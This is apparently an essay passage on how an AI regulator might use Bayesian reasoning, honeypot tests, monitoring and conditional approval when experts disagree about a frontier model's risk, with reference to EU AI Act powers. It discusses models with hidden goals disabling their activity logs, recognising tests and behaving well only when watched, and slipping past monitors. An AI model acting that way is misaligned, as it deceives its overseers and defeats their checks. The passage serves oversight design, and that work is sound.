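Suppose reviewers of a new model fall into two camps. The worried camp thinks the model has learned to hide its goals, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. The other camp puts it at 0.1%. The regulator gives the worried camp a weight of 20%, so the pooled risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

which is over its limit of 1%.

The camps agree on a warning sign. During a long task, engineers give the model what looks like an unwatched way to switch off its own activity log. The worried camp thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will use it. The other camp says 10%, because a harmless model might switch the log off to save time. Bayes' rule then gives the worried camp's new weight:

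- if the sign appears, (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%
- if the sign is absent, (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%.

If the sign appears, the pooled risk rises to 6.7% and the regulator refuses the model. If it is absent, the risk falls to 0.6% and the regulator approves the model. A test can provide much more evidence about one model than about the whole century, which was the subject of the dispute in the adversarial collaboration. There, learning the answer to one of the best questions would barely have narrowed the gap between the camps.

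The regulator can also work out whether the test is worth waiting for. Suppose again that approval brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm. Without the test, the regulator refuses the model and gets nothing. The test has a 76% chance of a clean result, after which approval is worth 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 units, so the test is worth about 0.29 units on average. If it took six months and the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth, it would still be worth about 0.21 units.

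Both camps have to write down their predictions before the test. This guards against a worried expert claiming, after a clean result, that only a very cunning model would have behaved so well. The weights the expert's theory could have after a clean result or a warning sign have to average out at the original 20%, like the forecasts in the adversarial collaboration. A clean result could therefore raise the theory's weight only if a warning sign would lower it, and hardly anyone would accept that in advance.

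### A test that the model can recognise

The worried camp's better reply is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Let *r* be the chance that a model with hidden goals recognises the test and behaves well because of it. If the worried camp is right, the chance of seeing the warning sign is then 0.8 × (1 − *r*). The other camp's figure stays at 10% if a harmless model has no reason to behave differently during a test.

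| Chance of recognising the test (*r*) | Worried camp's weight if the sign appears | Worried camp's weight if it is absent | Pooled risk if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 62% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 33% | 18% | 1.9% |

Once *r* is above 20%, the risk stays over the limit even after a clean result. The regulator would refuse the model whatever the result, so the test would not be worth any delay. The warning sign also becomes less informative as *r* rises, because a larger share of the signs would come from harmless models.

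The camps should therefore estimate *r* as well, and the regulator should focus on lowering it. Engineers could hide the test among real customer tasks, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test. Repeating the same test many times would help much less.

### Secrecy, delay and scarce reviewers

Some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that trade secrets should not limit what the EU panel can see, because its members already have a legal duty of secrecy (Shrishak, in *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*). This argument is good for trade secrets but weaker for a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, which could do great harm if one member's laptop were stolen. The regulator could show such a method to a few reviewers,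 including at least one dissenter, and publish a version of the dispute without it.

Evaluators appointed by the European Commission can see far more of a model than most of the scientific panel can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs of the evaluators' activity, which prevents the company from learning the tests and training the model to pass them. It may appoint panel members directly as evaluators, so a dissenter on the panel could get this access, but only if the Commission chose that person.

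Written answers take time, and an opponent of all frontier AI could file hundreds of objections. The regulator can set a deadline for objections, answer identical ones together, and require a full reply only to those that pass its credibility filter. In an emergency, it can restrict the model first and answer objections afterwards.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest constraint to ease. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 20 models a year each needed five reviewers for six weeks, the reviews would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 people working full time, not counting the time needed to answer objections or run extra tests.

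The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had "quietly hired" outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help its staff spot signs of models evading human oversight. The specialists may be excellent choices, but hiring them quietly makes that harder for others to check. Independence rules also shrink the pool of possible evaluators. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission has to consider the evaluator's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked with the companies that make them.

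A regulator with few reviewers should use them where dissent could change the outcome. If every credible estimate is far below the limit, a short review is enough. If two estimates are above the limit and three are below it, as in the original example, a longer review is worthwhile.

### Limited, temporary and monitored approval

A regulator that cannot settle a disagreement can approve a model with conditions, but the conditions need to address the dissenters' reasons. D fears that members of the public will misuse the model. If the regulator restricts it to vetted customers and this excludes 19 out of 20 would-be attackers, D's estimate might fall from 2% to 0.1%. The restriction would do little to reassure E, who fears that the model may have hidden goals, because such a model would be just as dangerous when used by vetted customers. E would be more reassured if the model could not act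 without supervision or access live computer systems.

Time limits on approvals can make the risk look misleadingly low. If E's 5% is the risk over one year, spread evenly, a three-month approval carries a risk of about 1.3%, but four such approvals in a row carry the full 5%. A short approval is useful only if the regulator learns something before renewing it.

Monitoring real use is the main way to learn, and it has an advantage over laboratory testing because the model has fewer signs of a test to recognise. However, an incident that the monitors miss has the same effect as a test that the model detects. If the worried camp expects an incident with 80% probability and the monitors would catch only half of such incidents, a clean record leaves that camp with a weight of 14%, as in the third row of the table. Before the regulator treats a clean record as reassuring, it should estimate how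 much its monitors miss by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many the monitors report.

An AI regulator could let a model's approval expire after a fixed period unless the developer supplies the evidence needed to renew it. An approval that continues until the regulator cancels it gives the developer little reason to produce inconvenient evidence, as the FDA's trouble in getting promised follow-up studies suggests. The EU sometimes grants a medicine conditional authorisation before the evidence is complete, but the authorisation lasts one year and the company has to apply to renew it.

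None of these conditions works once the public can download a model's weights. The regulator should therefore demand more evidence before it allows an open release, and it could ask for a period of restricted use first.

The EU has no approval to limit or renew, but it has some similar powers. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the model threatens serious damage and its provider appears to have broken the AI Act. The Commission can also reopen a closed case that might have led to a fine, on grounds including misleading information, broken commitments or a significant change in the model's systemic risk. An approval regulator could adopt those grounds and add the findings that its dissenters named before the decision. For the model in the example, it might approve six months of supervised use by vetted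 customers and commit to reopening the case if anyone breaks the safeguards, as D expects, or if the model behaves worse in real use than in tests, as E expects.
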